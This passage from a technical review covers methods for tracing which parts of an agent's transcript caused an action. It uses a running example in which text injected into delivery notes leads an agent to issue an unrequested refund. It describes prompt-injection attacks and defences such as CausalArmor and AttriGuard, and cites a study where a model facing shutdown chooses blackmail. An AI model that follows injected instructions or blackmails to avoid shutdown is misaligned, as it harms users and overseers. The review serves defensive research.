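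Deleting a component also brings the text before it closer to the text after it. If the delivery notes are 1,000 tokens long, deleting them puts the system prompt 1,000 tokens closer to the refund. If the model obeys nearby instructions more reliably, it would then be more likely to follow the ban on unrequested refunds. The resulting drop in the refund's probability would be attributed to the delivery notes, even though it has nothing to do with the injected line. Longer components cause larger shifts, so this error grows with length.

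The remaining text may also stop making sense. After the deletion, the agent's note refers to a request that is no longer in the transcript. The model might give the note less weight, which would lower the probability of the refund, or it might treat the note as true. A tool call without its output looks like a malfunction, which is one practical reason to treat a call and its output as a single component. Deleting a whole system prompt usually deletes the tool descriptions too, so the score partly measures whether the model can still write a valid call.

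There are three partial remedies, though none of them fixes the orphaned note. The simplest is to delete less, for example only the injected sentence instead of all the delivery notes. Another is to fill the gap with a placeholder of the same length, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention but did not choose. With an open model, an investigator can also block all attention to the deleted tokens, as in the training of AT2. This keeps every other token at its original position.

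Investigators can also replace the text with a realistic substitute, such as ordinary delivery notes with no request in them. The transcript then stays plausible up to the agent's note, and the score clearly measures how much more likely the refund was with the original notes than with ordinary ones. Because the score depends on the substitute, a ranking that holds for several substitutes is better evidence than one that holds for a single substitute.

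Replacement text can influence the model too. A placeholder such as "removed for security reasons" might make a model more cautious about any payment. To check for this, an investigator can replace an irrelevant lookup of similar length with the same placeholder. If the refund's probability changes, the placeholder itself is affecting it.

### Searching in groups with TracLLM

Leave-one-out becomes slow when a context has hundreds of parts. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes faster approximations, including one in which a small proxy model first discards the sources that look unimportant. But these approximations have the same limitation as leave-one-out. In the refund run, a proxy that resembled the agent might discard the delivery notes in the first round.

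Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, search in groups instead. To find the *K* most influential texts, their method works as follows:

1. It splits the context in half, then splits the halves, until it has more than *K* groups.
2. It scores each group as a whole and keeps the best *K*.
3. It splits each surviving group in half and scores the new groups, until every group contains a single text.

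With 200 texts and K = 5, the search starts from eight groups of 25 and takes six rounds. If each score uses 20 random orders, the search needs at most about 1,160 calls, compared with 4,000 for ordinary Shapley values with the same number of orders.

Removing text in groups can also help when a reason appears more than once. If the delivery notes and the agent's note are in the same group, removing that group removes both. But if they are in different groups, removing either one leaves the reason in the other, so leave-one-out can miss its effect. The result can therefore depend on where the transcript is split.

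TracLLM reduces this risk by running the search three times with different scores: the probability of the output with a group as the only context, the leave-one-out score, and a modified Shapley value. Each run returns *K* texts. Wang and colleagues then double the leave-one-out scores and give each text its largest score from any run. The modified Shapley value averages only the largest 20% of a group's gains. To explain why, Wang and colleagues use the example of two facts, that Alice is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither fact alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie, so whichever is added first gains little, and averaging over all orders lowers both scores.

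When each part is measured in its most favourable order, the injected line raises the probability in the refund run by 0.84, the agent's note by 0.86 and the order number by 0.46. Using these orders therefore moves the line and the note well ahead of the order number, but it doesn't separate the line from the note that echoes it.

Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM will find every responsible text when any one of a set of texts is enough to produce the output, or when the output requires all of them, provided *K* is at least the size of the set. The refund fits neither case because it requires the order number and either the line or the note.

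They tested the method on the same two attacks used to test AttnTrace. One plants instructions at random places, and the other plants false documents among search results. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions per attack.

| Method | Instructions: precision | Seconds | False documents: precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each text on its own | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
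| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 orders | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 | 1,876 | 0.89 | 304 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

Leave-one-out did badly because, with five planted instructions, deleting any one leaves four others that ask for the same thing. Scoring each text on its own avoided this problem and took about a hundredth of TracLLM's time on planted instructions, but it failed when an attack had two parts that worked only together. On GPT-4o-mini, it found 14% of the malicious passages in such an attack, compared with 95% for TracLLM. GPT-4o-mini's interface doesn't give the probabilities the method needs, so Wang and colleagues compared the wording of its outputs instead.

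Asking a model to name its own sources takes much less computation than removing text, but is easier to manipulate. On one set of questions, GPT-4o's precision on false documents fell from 0.88 to 0.50 when each document also contained an instruction not to cite it.

For contexts with many copies, Wang and colleagues repeat the search. They delete the five texts that TracLLM identifies, check whether the model still gives the attacker's answer, and if it does, run TracLLM again on the remaining text. With ten planted instructions, this took 2.11 runs on average and cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. An investigator could use the same check on any ranking, since it tests all the suspected texts together.

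The results aren't broken down by position, but the random placement of the instructions puts some limits on the possible position bias. With one planted instruction, TracLLM found 93% of the malicious passages on average, so any stretch of text where it always failed could cover only about 7% of the positions, although a milder weakness could extend further. The test with five instructions is less informative because TracLLM missed 23% of the malicious passages, and all the misses could have come from one part of the text. Some of them occurred because TracLLM could name only five passages and some instructions ran across two. In both tests, the model wrote nothing between the planted text and its answer that repeated the instruction, so the results don't cover the problem that makes the refund run difficult.

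### Removal tests while an agent runs

Two systems from 2026 use tests of this kind to stop an agent before it acts on injected text. They can sometimes block the action even when their scores would be poor evidence of what caused it.

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent whenever it is about to do something risky, such as sending a message or moving money. A proxy model computes leave-one-out scores for the user's request and for each tool output. With *m* tool outputs, this takes *m* + 2 calls, which can run in parallel. If any tool output scores higher than the user's request, another model rewrites that output to remove instructions. The system then replaces all the agent's reasoning after the first suspicious output with a placeholder, and the agent chooses its action again.

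Kim and colleagues added the last step, masking the agent's earlier reasoning, because cleaning the tool output was often not enough. In one example, a user asks an agent to follow the notices in a landlord's file, where an attacker has planted a claim that the full contents will appear only after a payment. Even with that text cleaned, the agent sent the money because it had already written in its reasoning that the payment was necessary. With the reasoning masked, it looked up the scheduled rent payment instead. On average, attacks succeeded 1.75% of the time without masking and 0.29% with it.

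This is direct evidence that an agent's own text can carry an injected instruction after the original is removed. The size of the effect is less certain, because the placeholder in the published example also includes a reminder to "focus on the user request", which may account for some of the improvement.

Suppose that deleting the customer's question in the refund run leaves the refund's probability unchanged, so the question scores 0. The delivery notes score 0.02 and the order number lookup scores 0.69, so CausalArmor would clean both and mask the agent's note. This would probably prevent the refund, even though the harmless lookup scores far higher than the attack. But the delivery notes score only slightly higher than the question. If the question scored 0.03, CausalArmor would clean only the order number lookup, leaving the injected line and the agent's note in place. In Kim and colleagues'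 tests, successful attacks usually produced a much wider gap.

Repeating an instruction in several tool outputs could narrow that gap, since removing one copy would leave the others in place. Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker might spread influence thinly, and they suggest testing groups of outputs in future. But they argue that an attack written in ordinary language still needs one decisive passage to trigger the action. This argument works better for instructions split into parts than for repeated ones, because leave-one-out gives full credit to each part when all are necessary, but very little to any copy when one is enough.

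He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, avoid the problem of copies by changing all the tool outputs at once. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, their system gives the agent's model a second version of the transcript. This version keeps the agent's earlier actions, but an auxiliary model has rewritten every tool output to make it less commanding. The auxiliary model turns code-like structures into plain descriptions, and "You should send the report" into a statement that the text says the report should be sent. If the agent's model no longer proposes an equivalent call, the system blocks the original one.

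The rewriting keeps facts the agent needs that deletion would remove. It is imperfect, so He and colleagues use the rewritten version only for checking. When an agent worked directly from the rewritten outputs, it completed 62% of ordinary tasks, compared with 71% in the normal setup.

On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents facing injected text, the strongest attacks succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash about 33% of the time. With AttriGuard, none of the four standard attacks succeeded. Attackers who could study the defence and refine their wording succeeded in 4 of 61 cases (6.6%), and each success involved an action that could plausibly have been part of the user's task. AttriGuard roughly doubles the number of tokens the agent uses.

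Long runs are harder for AttriGuard because every legitimate call has to pass the test. If a harmless difference between the two versions blocked 1% of calls, a run of 18 calls would have a 17% chance of at least one wrong block. Llama 3.3's completion rate on travel tasks, which could take up to 18 calls, was about 20 percentage points lower with the defence than without it.

For an investigator, the result is also less specific than a score for each component, because it indicates that the tool outputs together led to a call but not which of them did. The second version also keeps the agent's earlier actions word for word, including any notes among them. He and colleagues do this deliberately, since an agent running freely on the rewritten outputs might act differently for unrelated reasons. In the refund run, however, the transcript would then contain the weakened delivery notes and an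 unchanged note that a refund is due. The model might well propose the refund again, and the system would then treat an action that originated in injected text as one the user's request supports.

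## Changing a step and rerunning the agent

Measuring a component's total effect requires rerunning the agent, because removal tests keep the agent's later text fixed. Rerunning also avoids the position biases of attention weights and gradients, because it uses neither. But it has its own position effects, which depend mostly on which sets of runs an investigator compares.

### From a restored state to a difference in rates

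To test the agent's note in the refund run (component 4), an investigator would take these steps:

1. Restore everything as it stood just before the note, including the transcript up to component 3 and any files, orders and balances the agent could reach.
2. Let the model write component 4 again, or replace it with other text.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, with its tools responding as they would have at the time.
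4. Repeat this many times from the same state and count the runs that end in a refund.
5. Compare that rate with the rate in another set of runs.

A single rerun is weak evidence, and even 20 leave a wide margin of error. If 6 of 20 reruns end in a refund, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 15% to 52%. If 30 of 100 do, it runs from 22% to 40%. These are Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions.

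Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* defines five changes an investigator can make at a step: redraw the agent's action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's output, edit the history the agent sees, or switch to another model from that step onwards. Shah bases attribution on the redraw. Redrawing varies only the random sampling, so if it often changes the outcome, something from that step onwards must have mattered.

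### Why early steps look guilty

Suppose a run has three steps and only the second matters. At that step the agent makes a harmful choice 30% of the time, and it did so in the recorded run. Redrawing step 2 cuts the rate of harm from 100% to 30%. Redrawing step 1 also cuts it to 30%, because the agent then has to write step 2 again. Redrawing step 3 leaves it at 100%. If the decisive step were the twentieth, each of the 19 irrelevant steps before it would appear to have the same effect.

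Shah identifies this confound and deals with it by blaming the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the example, that is step 2, the last step where deciding again could have prevented the harm. Shah also tested the rule on an artificial three-step run in which the middle step was decisive, and the rule picked that step.

Subtraction offers another solution. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score AI models on how well they diagnose failed runs. The model being tested names a step and supplies a better action, and the agent continues from that action five times. The agent also continues five times from its original action at the same step, and Canale and Soulis subtract the second success rate from the first. This removes any success the agent would have had just by trying the rest again. The same comparison works for redraws:

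| Step | Harm after redrawing it and everything later | Harm after keeping it and redrawing the rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 100% | 70 points |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

In symbols, let V(h_t) be the probability of a good outcome when the agent continues from its history after *t* steps. Redrawing step *t* gives V(h_(t−1)), and keeping it gives V(h_t), so the credit for step *t* is

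Δ_t = V(h_(t−1)) − V(h_t)

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measure this quantity on real coding agents.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failed runs in a simulated back office. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 points. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. Always naming the last step does well on some benchmarks that use labels, but it was a poor strategy here.

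### More reruns can move the blame later

The latest-step rule depends on whether an effect is distinguishable from zero, not on how large it is. This weakness follows from the rule's definition, though Shah does not discuss it. Suppose an agent makes a bad decision early on and writes a confirmation just before acting on it, and redrawing the confirmation rescues 10% of runs. With 20 reruns, the investigator would expect about two rescues. Shah uses a bootstrap interval for these differences. Here, it comes from repeatedly drawing 20 results at random, with replacement, from the 20 observed. For 2 rescues in 20, the interval runs from 0% to 25%, which includes zero, so the blame stays with the earlier decision. For 10 rescues in 100, it runs from 5% to 16%, so the blame moves to the confirmation, even though the agent is the same and only the number of reruns has changed.

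Four rescues are enough to exclude an effect of zero, whether they come from 20 reruns or 2,000. Investigators will therefore tend to blame a late step after about 400 reruns, even if changing it rescues only 1% of runs. Setting a minimum effect in advance, such as 20 percentage points, would prevent this.

Reporting Δ for every step also helps. If the chance of a good outcome is 70% just before the decision, 10% just before the confirmation and zero after it, the decision gets 60 points and the confirmation gets 10. However, Δ gives later steps more of the blame when a bad outcome requires two mistakes. This happens in Shah's second artificial test, where the published total implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time. The chance of a good outcome is then 91% at the start, 70% after the first mistake and zero after the second. The first mistake gets 21 points and the second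 gets 70, although the two steps have identical roles. The latest-step rule selects only the second. Shapley values computed from reruns were nearly equal, at 0.44 and 0.45.

### Separating the decision from the text behind it

Redrawing the agent's steps cannot remove the injected line from the refund run, because the tool will return the same delivery notes, including that line, if the agent redraws its call in component 3. The latest-step rule would at best point to component 4, where the agent decided that a refund was due. In Shah's own demonstration, a support agent follows an injected request, and the report similarly names the decision as the cause and displays the injected text as part of the context.

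To measure the line's influence, the investigator makes a separate edit, replacing the tool output with ordinary delivery notes, and reruns the agent from there. The investigator should compare these reruns with reruns that keep the original notes. If 60 of 100 reruns with the original notes end in a refund, and 1 of 100 with the ordinary notes does, the line's total effect is 59 percentage points. Comparing the edited reruns with the recorded run, whose refund counts as 100%, would give 99 points, 40 of which would be due to chance in the agent's later choices.

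### Reruns of real coding agents

Shen and colleagues applied the method to failed runs of two open-weight agents on software repair tasks. They restored a state by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh container. After each command, they compared the output and the changed files with the recording, and dropped the whole run at the first mismatch. For their main agent, 74% of runs passed. Such a filter could exclude distant causes more often than near ones, because longer runs have more chances to fail the check. If each step has a 1% chance of a mismatch, a ten-step run has a 90% chance of passing and a fifty-step run has a 61% chance.

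They first reran the agent 8 times from every fifth or tenth step. Where the success rate dropped sharply between two restart points, they searched the steps in between, and they raised the number of reruns to 32 on each side of the largest drop. In one run, the agent's success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at step 6, when it searched for the wrong class. No error message appeared at that point.

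In 30 of the 47 failed runs, the agent's chance of success fell over several steps, and no single step accounted for half the loss. In simulations based on the measured success rates, the full procedure found the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. Even after hundreds of reruns, the evidence may therefore be too imprecise to support an incident report that names one step.

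The answer also depends on the rule for choosing a step. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run, while Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes a tool that looks for the first step from which the agent could not recover. In Shen and colleagues' runs, the point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest drop. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. Half of them contained their decisive error by step 7, half were past recovery by about step 12, and half showed visible signs of failure by about step 16, but the median gap between the error and the point of no return within a run was one step. The two rules will therefore pick nearly the same step in many runs and widely separated steps in others.

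A limit on the number of steps creates another position effect. An agent with a limit of 100 steps has 20 left when a rerun starts at step 80, so its success rate can fall because it runs out of steps. In Shen and colleagues' main experiment, 31% of reruns used up their remaining steps. They repeated the first stage for ten runs, giving the agent the full limit at every restart point. The decisive step stayed within three steps of its original place in six runs and moved later in the other four.

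### When another model writes the correction

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces steps with corrections instead of redrawing them. For each step of a failed run, a language model writes three small corrections. The step counts as responsible if any of the three turns the failure into a success. Across four sets of tasks, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

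Only the programming tasks involved real execution, with tests in an isolated container. For arithmetic and web research, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. The prompt for the corrections contained the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without that answer, the share of corrections that worked fell from 63% to 41% on one set of research questions and from 65% to 59% on the other. A successful correction is therefore weaker evidence that the original step caused the failure, because a correction informed by the answer could make the run succeed even if that step was harmless.

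The method also lacks a comparison in which the agent keeps the original step and reruns the rest. Suppose rerunning the later steps would succeed 20% of the time whatever happened at the step being tested. An irrelevant step would then have a 49% chance of counting as responsible over three tries. Bonagiri and colleagues report that most repaired runs had only one or two responsible steps. But in one of their tests, on 100 arithmetic runs with five corrections per step, at least two corrections succeeded for 615 of the 825 steps. By that measure, about six steps per run would count as responsible.

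A repair can succeed even if nobody has found what caused the failure. On the programming tasks, having the model criticise and revise its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow, though its edits were larger. CausalFlow is more convincing as a method for finding small repairs than for identifying the step that caused the failure.

### Rerunning a model's reasoning sentence by sentence

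Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used reruns to study how sentences in a model's written reasoning affect its final answer. They took 20 solutions to hard maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each, and generated 100 reruns from each sentence position. They compared reruns that kept a sentence with reruns in which the model wrote something else there. They left out reruns in which the new sentence meant much the same as the original, since those couldn't show what would happen without the idea.

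The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of final answers:

D = Σ_a p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of reruns that reach answer *a* when the sentence is replaced with a different one, and q(a) is the share that reach it with the original. The score is zero if the shares are the same. Both sets of reruns resample everything after the sentence, so an irrelevant early sentence should score close to zero.

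An older technique stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Calculations had the largest effects under that technique, while plans and moments of reconsideration mattered more with reruns. One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until sentence 13, where it began converting the number to decimal. Reruns that kept this sentence reached the right answer, 19, much more often. The older technique didn't show the sentence's importance because the model hadn't yet done the conversion when it was made to answer. That technique therefore attributes the effect to the later calculation, even when an earlier plan made that calculation almost certain to follow.

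Bogdan and colleagues also measured direct effects, by blocking all attention to one sentence and recording how the predictions for each later sentence changed. These effects correlated only weakly with the rerun scores, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. This fits the idea that direct effects become a poorer guide to total effects as distance grows, although noise in the reruns lowers both correlations.

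Redrawing a sentence doesn't always remove its idea, because the model may write the same thing later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in a test scenario where a model facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. When an idea came back, they redrew the sentence at its new position, and they counted the rounds until the idea stayed away. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. Without these repeated redraws, all types of sentence had looked about equally important. In the refund run, the agent could write a neutral note when component 4 is redrawn, then conclude at component 6 that a refund was due. The refund rate would barely fall, even though that conclusion led to the refund.

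Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences intended to discourage blackmail, such as doubts and ethical objections. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models or taken from the same model in another context had effects close to zero. The models often ignored or quickly overrode sentences they would not have written themselves. Effects were much larger when the researchers had the model regenerate the passage and chose a version in which the doubt or objection appeared in the model's own text. In some of these cases, blackmail stopped entirely.

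An investigator who replaces the agent's note with "no refund is due" could therefore underestimate how much the note mattered. It would be better to regenerate the note until the agent reaches that conclusion itself. This advice doesn't apply to tool outputs, because the agent doesn't write them.

### Checking that the rerun starts from the same place

A restored state can look identical to the original and still lead to a different continuation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model, in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored exact copies of 24 saved states and compared what followed with the original runs. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original, and when tools failed 20% of the time, 20 did. Restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another,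 so comparing the copies would not have revealed the problem. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once they saved that position too, every continuation matched the original.

Estimating a rate doesn't require exact repetition. If tools fail equally often in both sets of reruns, the comparison can be fair even though different calls fail, and in this experiment the final result never changed. A systematic difference is more serious because, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out, averaging more reruns cannot generally remove it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a possible source of such a difference in another environment. When they restored the database files, the software kept using a copy in memory and gave no error message, so each rerun could have started from the state left by the previous one.

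A useful check is to restore a state and rerun the agent without editing anything. Shen and colleagues did this from the start of five runs, and the success rates were statistically compatible with those of ordinary runs on the same tasks.

The language model's output can also vary between runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model hosted by an outside provider, and none of the four responses they could compare matched the original, while all 34 matched on a server they controlled. Shah recommends publishing the share of replayed actions that match the recording, but gives no figure for it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no published measurement of the kind they recommend for any method of rerunning agents.

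Rerunning an agent is harder when its tools act on the real world. Rerunning the refund 100 times with the shop's real payment system, for example, could pay the customer 100 times. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and leave real side effects out of scope. A simulation can reuse recorded outputs only as long as the agent makes the same calls as before. When the agent makes a new call, the simulation has to supply an answer, which may influence the outcome. A rerun from component 3 can need many such answers, while one from component 8 may need only one, so estimates for distant causes depend more on the quality of the simulation.

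Reruns from early steps also take more computation, because each one regenerates more of the run. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 reruns for each failed run, including about 55 used only to check AI judges' answers. At 100 reruns per sentence, a solution of average length in *Thought Anchors* would take about 14,400 reruns. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation as the main limitation of their approach and consider it better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

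Some methods save compute by avoiding a full rerun, but they measure less. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) edits the context and resamples only the next decision, partly because full reruns can diverge for unrelated reasons. In the refund run, this would show whether the agent still writes its note after reading ordinary delivery notes, but not how often a refund follows. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) predicts the result of a rerun without running one. Such a prediction can help an investigator choose which steps to rerun first, but it cannot replace the rerun.

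## Following influence through the agent's own later text

Rerunning the agent shows how much the refund depended on the delivery notes, but it can take hundreds of runs. Scoring more of the recorded transcript takes less computation. The investigator works out what made the refund likely and what made the agent's own note likely, then passes the note's credit back to the text that made it likely. This can restore credit to early text if the scores for the individual links are sound.

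### Passing credit back along a graph

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, did this for models that write several sentences of reasoning before an answer. Earlier methods added up the prompt's direct links to the answer and discarded the links that ran through the reasoning. Their method, CAGE, keeps those links:

1. An existing attribution method scores how much each earlier sentence contributed to each sentence the model wrote. The earlier sentences include the model's own.
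2. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that the links into each sentence add up to 1.
3. It multiplies the links along every route from the answer back to the prompt and adds up the products, as attention rollout does across a model's layers.

Let A_ij be the share of sentence *i*'s credit that goes to the earlier sentence *j*. With *I* as the identity matrix, the credit over all routes is

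Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)^(−1)

*A* holds the direct links between sentences, *A*² holds the routes that pass through one intermediate sentence, and higher powers hold longer routes. The series ends because every link runs from a sentence to an earlier one.

Tool outputs in an agent's transcript also come from outside the model, so credit must be able to stop at them. Suppose the refund's direct links are 0.1 to the delivery notes, 0.6 to the agent's note and 0.3 to the order number lookup. The agent's note has links of 0.9 to the delivery notes and 0.1 to the system prompt. The delivery notes then get 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 of the credit, compared with 0.1 from the direct link alone.

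If credit did not stop at tool outputs, it would continue from the delivery notes to whatever made the agent fetch them, and the customer's harmless question would get credit that belongs to the injected line. But stopping there also misses some real influence. The agent looked up the order number because its note said a refund was due, yet the note gets none of the lookup's 0.3. An investigator can reduce this problem by scoring each tool call separately from its output and passing back only the call's credit.

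Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five attribution methods to compute the links. In one test they added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and counted how many of the relevant sentences received 0.5 to 1.5 times an even share of the credit. Passing credit back raised this coverage by 40% on average and by 134% at most. The gain depended heavily on the attribution method. When the links were computed by removing sentences, coverage on Qwen 3 4B rose from 0.19 to 0.44, but with integrated gradients on Qwen 3 8B it stayed at 0.58.

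That measure favours an even spread, and passing credit back may produce one just by averaging over more sentences. A deletion test gives better evidence. Walker and Ewetz removed the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and recorded how quickly the original output became improbable. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in their main results, by 16% on average on maths problems and 11% on two other sets of questions. The prompts were short and involved no tools, so these figures may not apply to agents.

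### Errors that travel with the credit

A graph can only pass on the credit that the underlying method has given. In the earlier removal example, leave-one-out scored the delivery notes at 0.02, the agent's note at 0.05 and the order number at 0.69. After step 2, the agent's note has 7% of the credit and the order number has 91%. Even if nine-tenths of the note's share goes back to the delivery notes, they get only 9%. The delivery notes and the agent's note each score low because the other remains when one is removed, and the graph can't correct that.

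Position bias also compounds across links. If a fifth of the credit at every link wrongly goes to a nearby tool output, an origin five links back receives 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the credit it should.

The rules in step 2 also cause errors. With negative scores set to zero, the graph can't show that the system prompt made the refund less likely. And because the links must add up to 1, all the credit for a routine remark is assigned to earlier text, even if the agent would have written that remark after almost any transcript. Walker and Ewetz give practical reasons for keeping both rules. Negative values cancel and change sign as they pass through the graph, and relaxing either rule made the explanations considerably worse.

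The result isn't a total effect either, because the graph follows the text the agent actually wrote and can't show whether the agent would have reached the same decision another way without the injected line. The full graph also takes more computation. With 23 components that all contain agent-written text, leave-one-out needs about 300 model calls for the full graph and 24 for the action alone.

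### When a summary has replaced the original

Suppose the shop's software shortens the history before the lookups, replacing components 2 to 4 with a summary that ends "a refund is due". The delivery notes were not in the model's context when it issued the refund, so their direct effect is zero and all their influence passed through the summary. An investigator who scores the complete log puts the notes back into the context and may find a direct influence they could not have had. Scoring only the text that was in the model's context avoids this mistake, but it traces the refund back only as far as the summary.

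To trace influence back past the summary, the investigator needs two calculations. One attributes the refund to parts of the model's actual input, and the other attributes the summary to parts of the text that the summarising model read. If the summary has 0.7 of the credit for the refund and 0.8 of its content comes from the delivery notes, the notes get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the credit. If the software later summarises the summary, and 0.8 of the new summary comes from the old one, the notes' share falls to about 0.45. Both calculations require logs that keep the original messages and the exact input to every call, including the calls that wrote the summaries.

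Scoring the summary sentence by sentence also helps. If nine of its ten sentences describe the order and one mentions the refund, scoring the summary as a single unit passes most of the credit to text unrelated to the refund.

A summary can also influence an action by leaving something out. If the customer had written "I don't want a refund, just the parcel" and the summary had dropped that sentence, no text would remain for the graph to score. The investigator would have to put the sentence back and see whether the refund becomes less likely.

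### Late signs of an early error

People studying a failed run usually want to know which step introduced the error, and the agent's later text can also mislead them. An agent that makes a small mistake may then produce error messages, failed retries and a confident wrong answer, all of which look worse than the mistake. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this downstream contamination. Their method, SOAP, scores each step separately and then passes evidence of failure back to earlier steps.

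The base score compares a step with steps from other failed runs. An open model reads the transcript up to the step, and SOAP averages the model's internal representations of the step's tokens into one vector v_t. Most steps in the reference runs are ordinary, so the main directions in which their vectors vary mostly describe ordinary behaviour. From the 20 strongest directions, SOAP selects a band *C* of neighbouring ones, u_c, and computes

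S_t = 1 / (q_t + ε), where q_t = (1/|C|) · Σ_c (v_t · u_c)²

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Steps that contain the decisive error tend to have a smaller q_t and therefore a higher score.

SOAP then measures how much attention the tokens of each step *t* pay to each earlier step *i*. It keeps only the strongest of these links and scales them to add up to 1, which gives the weights w_it. Each step's final score is its own base score plus a share γ of the average score of the later steps that link to it:

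B_i = Σ_t w_it S_t / Σ_t w_it

final score = S_i + γ · B_i

Dividing by the sum of the weights prevents early steps from scoring higher just because more steps follow them. Unlike CAGE, SOAP passes evidence back over only one link.

In one published example, a team of agents had to find a command shown in a video. The scores are in thousandths, γ is 0.6, and each step keeps only its strongest link. The links in the table follow from the published scores.

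| Step | What happened | Base score | Strongest link | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An agent restates the task | 12.32 | | 19.94 |
| 1 | An agent submits code that can't handle an empty search result | 17.44 | 0 | 30.42 |
| 2 | The terminal reports a crash | 21.64 | 1 | 21.64 |
| 3 | An agent asks the others to open the link | 15.76 | 0 | 28.63 |
| 4 | The agent repeats its instructions | 21.45 | 3 | 21.45 |
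| 5 | The run ends without an answer | 4.87 | 0 | 4.87 |

The crash report has the highest base score. SOAP adds 0.6 × 21.64 to the faulty code's score, which moves it to first place, in agreement with the human label. If every step had passed its evidence to the step before it, the crash report would have ranked first with a score of 31.10, so the attention links affected the ranking.

An error can also spread through the agent's own notes. In a run about posting a DVD to Colombia, an agent at step 8 opened a FedEx page that showed no price. The coordinating agent then wrote that it had the FedEx information, and the team worked on that assumption for the next 65 steps. The base score was highest at step 73, the last step. SOAP put step 8 ahead of step 73, 2.74 to 2.65, partly because the last step has no later steps to add to its score.

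### How much the attention links add

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP on Who&When, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published with their definition of a decisive error. It contains 126 failed runs by software-assembled teams of agents and 58 by a human-designed team. The table compares corrections to the same base score, which was computed with Qwen3.5-9B. CORRECT-Error is a larger collection of 2,226 failed runs.

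| Correction | Who&When, software-built teams | CORRECT-Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.15% | 61.38% |
| Even average over all later steps | 40.21% | 60.78% |
| Best penalty on late steps | 40.74% | 61.62% |
| Earliest of the five highest scores | 21.16% | 4.51% |
| Attention links | 47.62% | 61.78% |

On the Who&When runs, adding a simple preference for early steps to the base score raises accuracy by less than two percentage points, while adding the attention links raises it by more than eight. These figures are averages over three random test sets of 63 runs each. Across all three sets, the attention links gave 90 correct answers, the best penalty favoring early steps gave 77, and the base score gave 74.

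The gain depends on discarding most of the links. Accuracy falls to 41.80% if each step keeps its two strongest links instead of one, and to 40.21% if each step keeps them all, the same as an even average that ignores attention. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, keeping all the links did slightly worse than the base score. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose the number of links using separate labelled runs, so an investigator with a new kind of agent would also need some.

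Elsewhere the links helped little. They added 0.4 points on CORRECT-Error. On the Who&When runs by the hand-designed team, they added about one point with Qwen, and the tuning procedure switched them off with the DeepSeek model. Qwen did best with the earliest quarter of its attention layers, while the DeepSeek model did best with the last quarter, where each token already carries information from many others.

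Long runs leave a gap much like the one a summary leaves. The model reads at most 8,192 tokens, so SOAP drops the oldest steps from longer transcripts. A late step can't link to an error that was dropped from its input, even if a middle step connects the two, because SOAP passes evidence across only one link.

### Asking a language model to name the step

The simplest method is to give a language model the transcript and ask which step caused the failure. When Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When in 2025, their best method identified the right step 14.2% of the time, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 did not solve the problem. *AgenTracer* (2026) likewise reported that the accuracy of reasoning models was generally below 10%.

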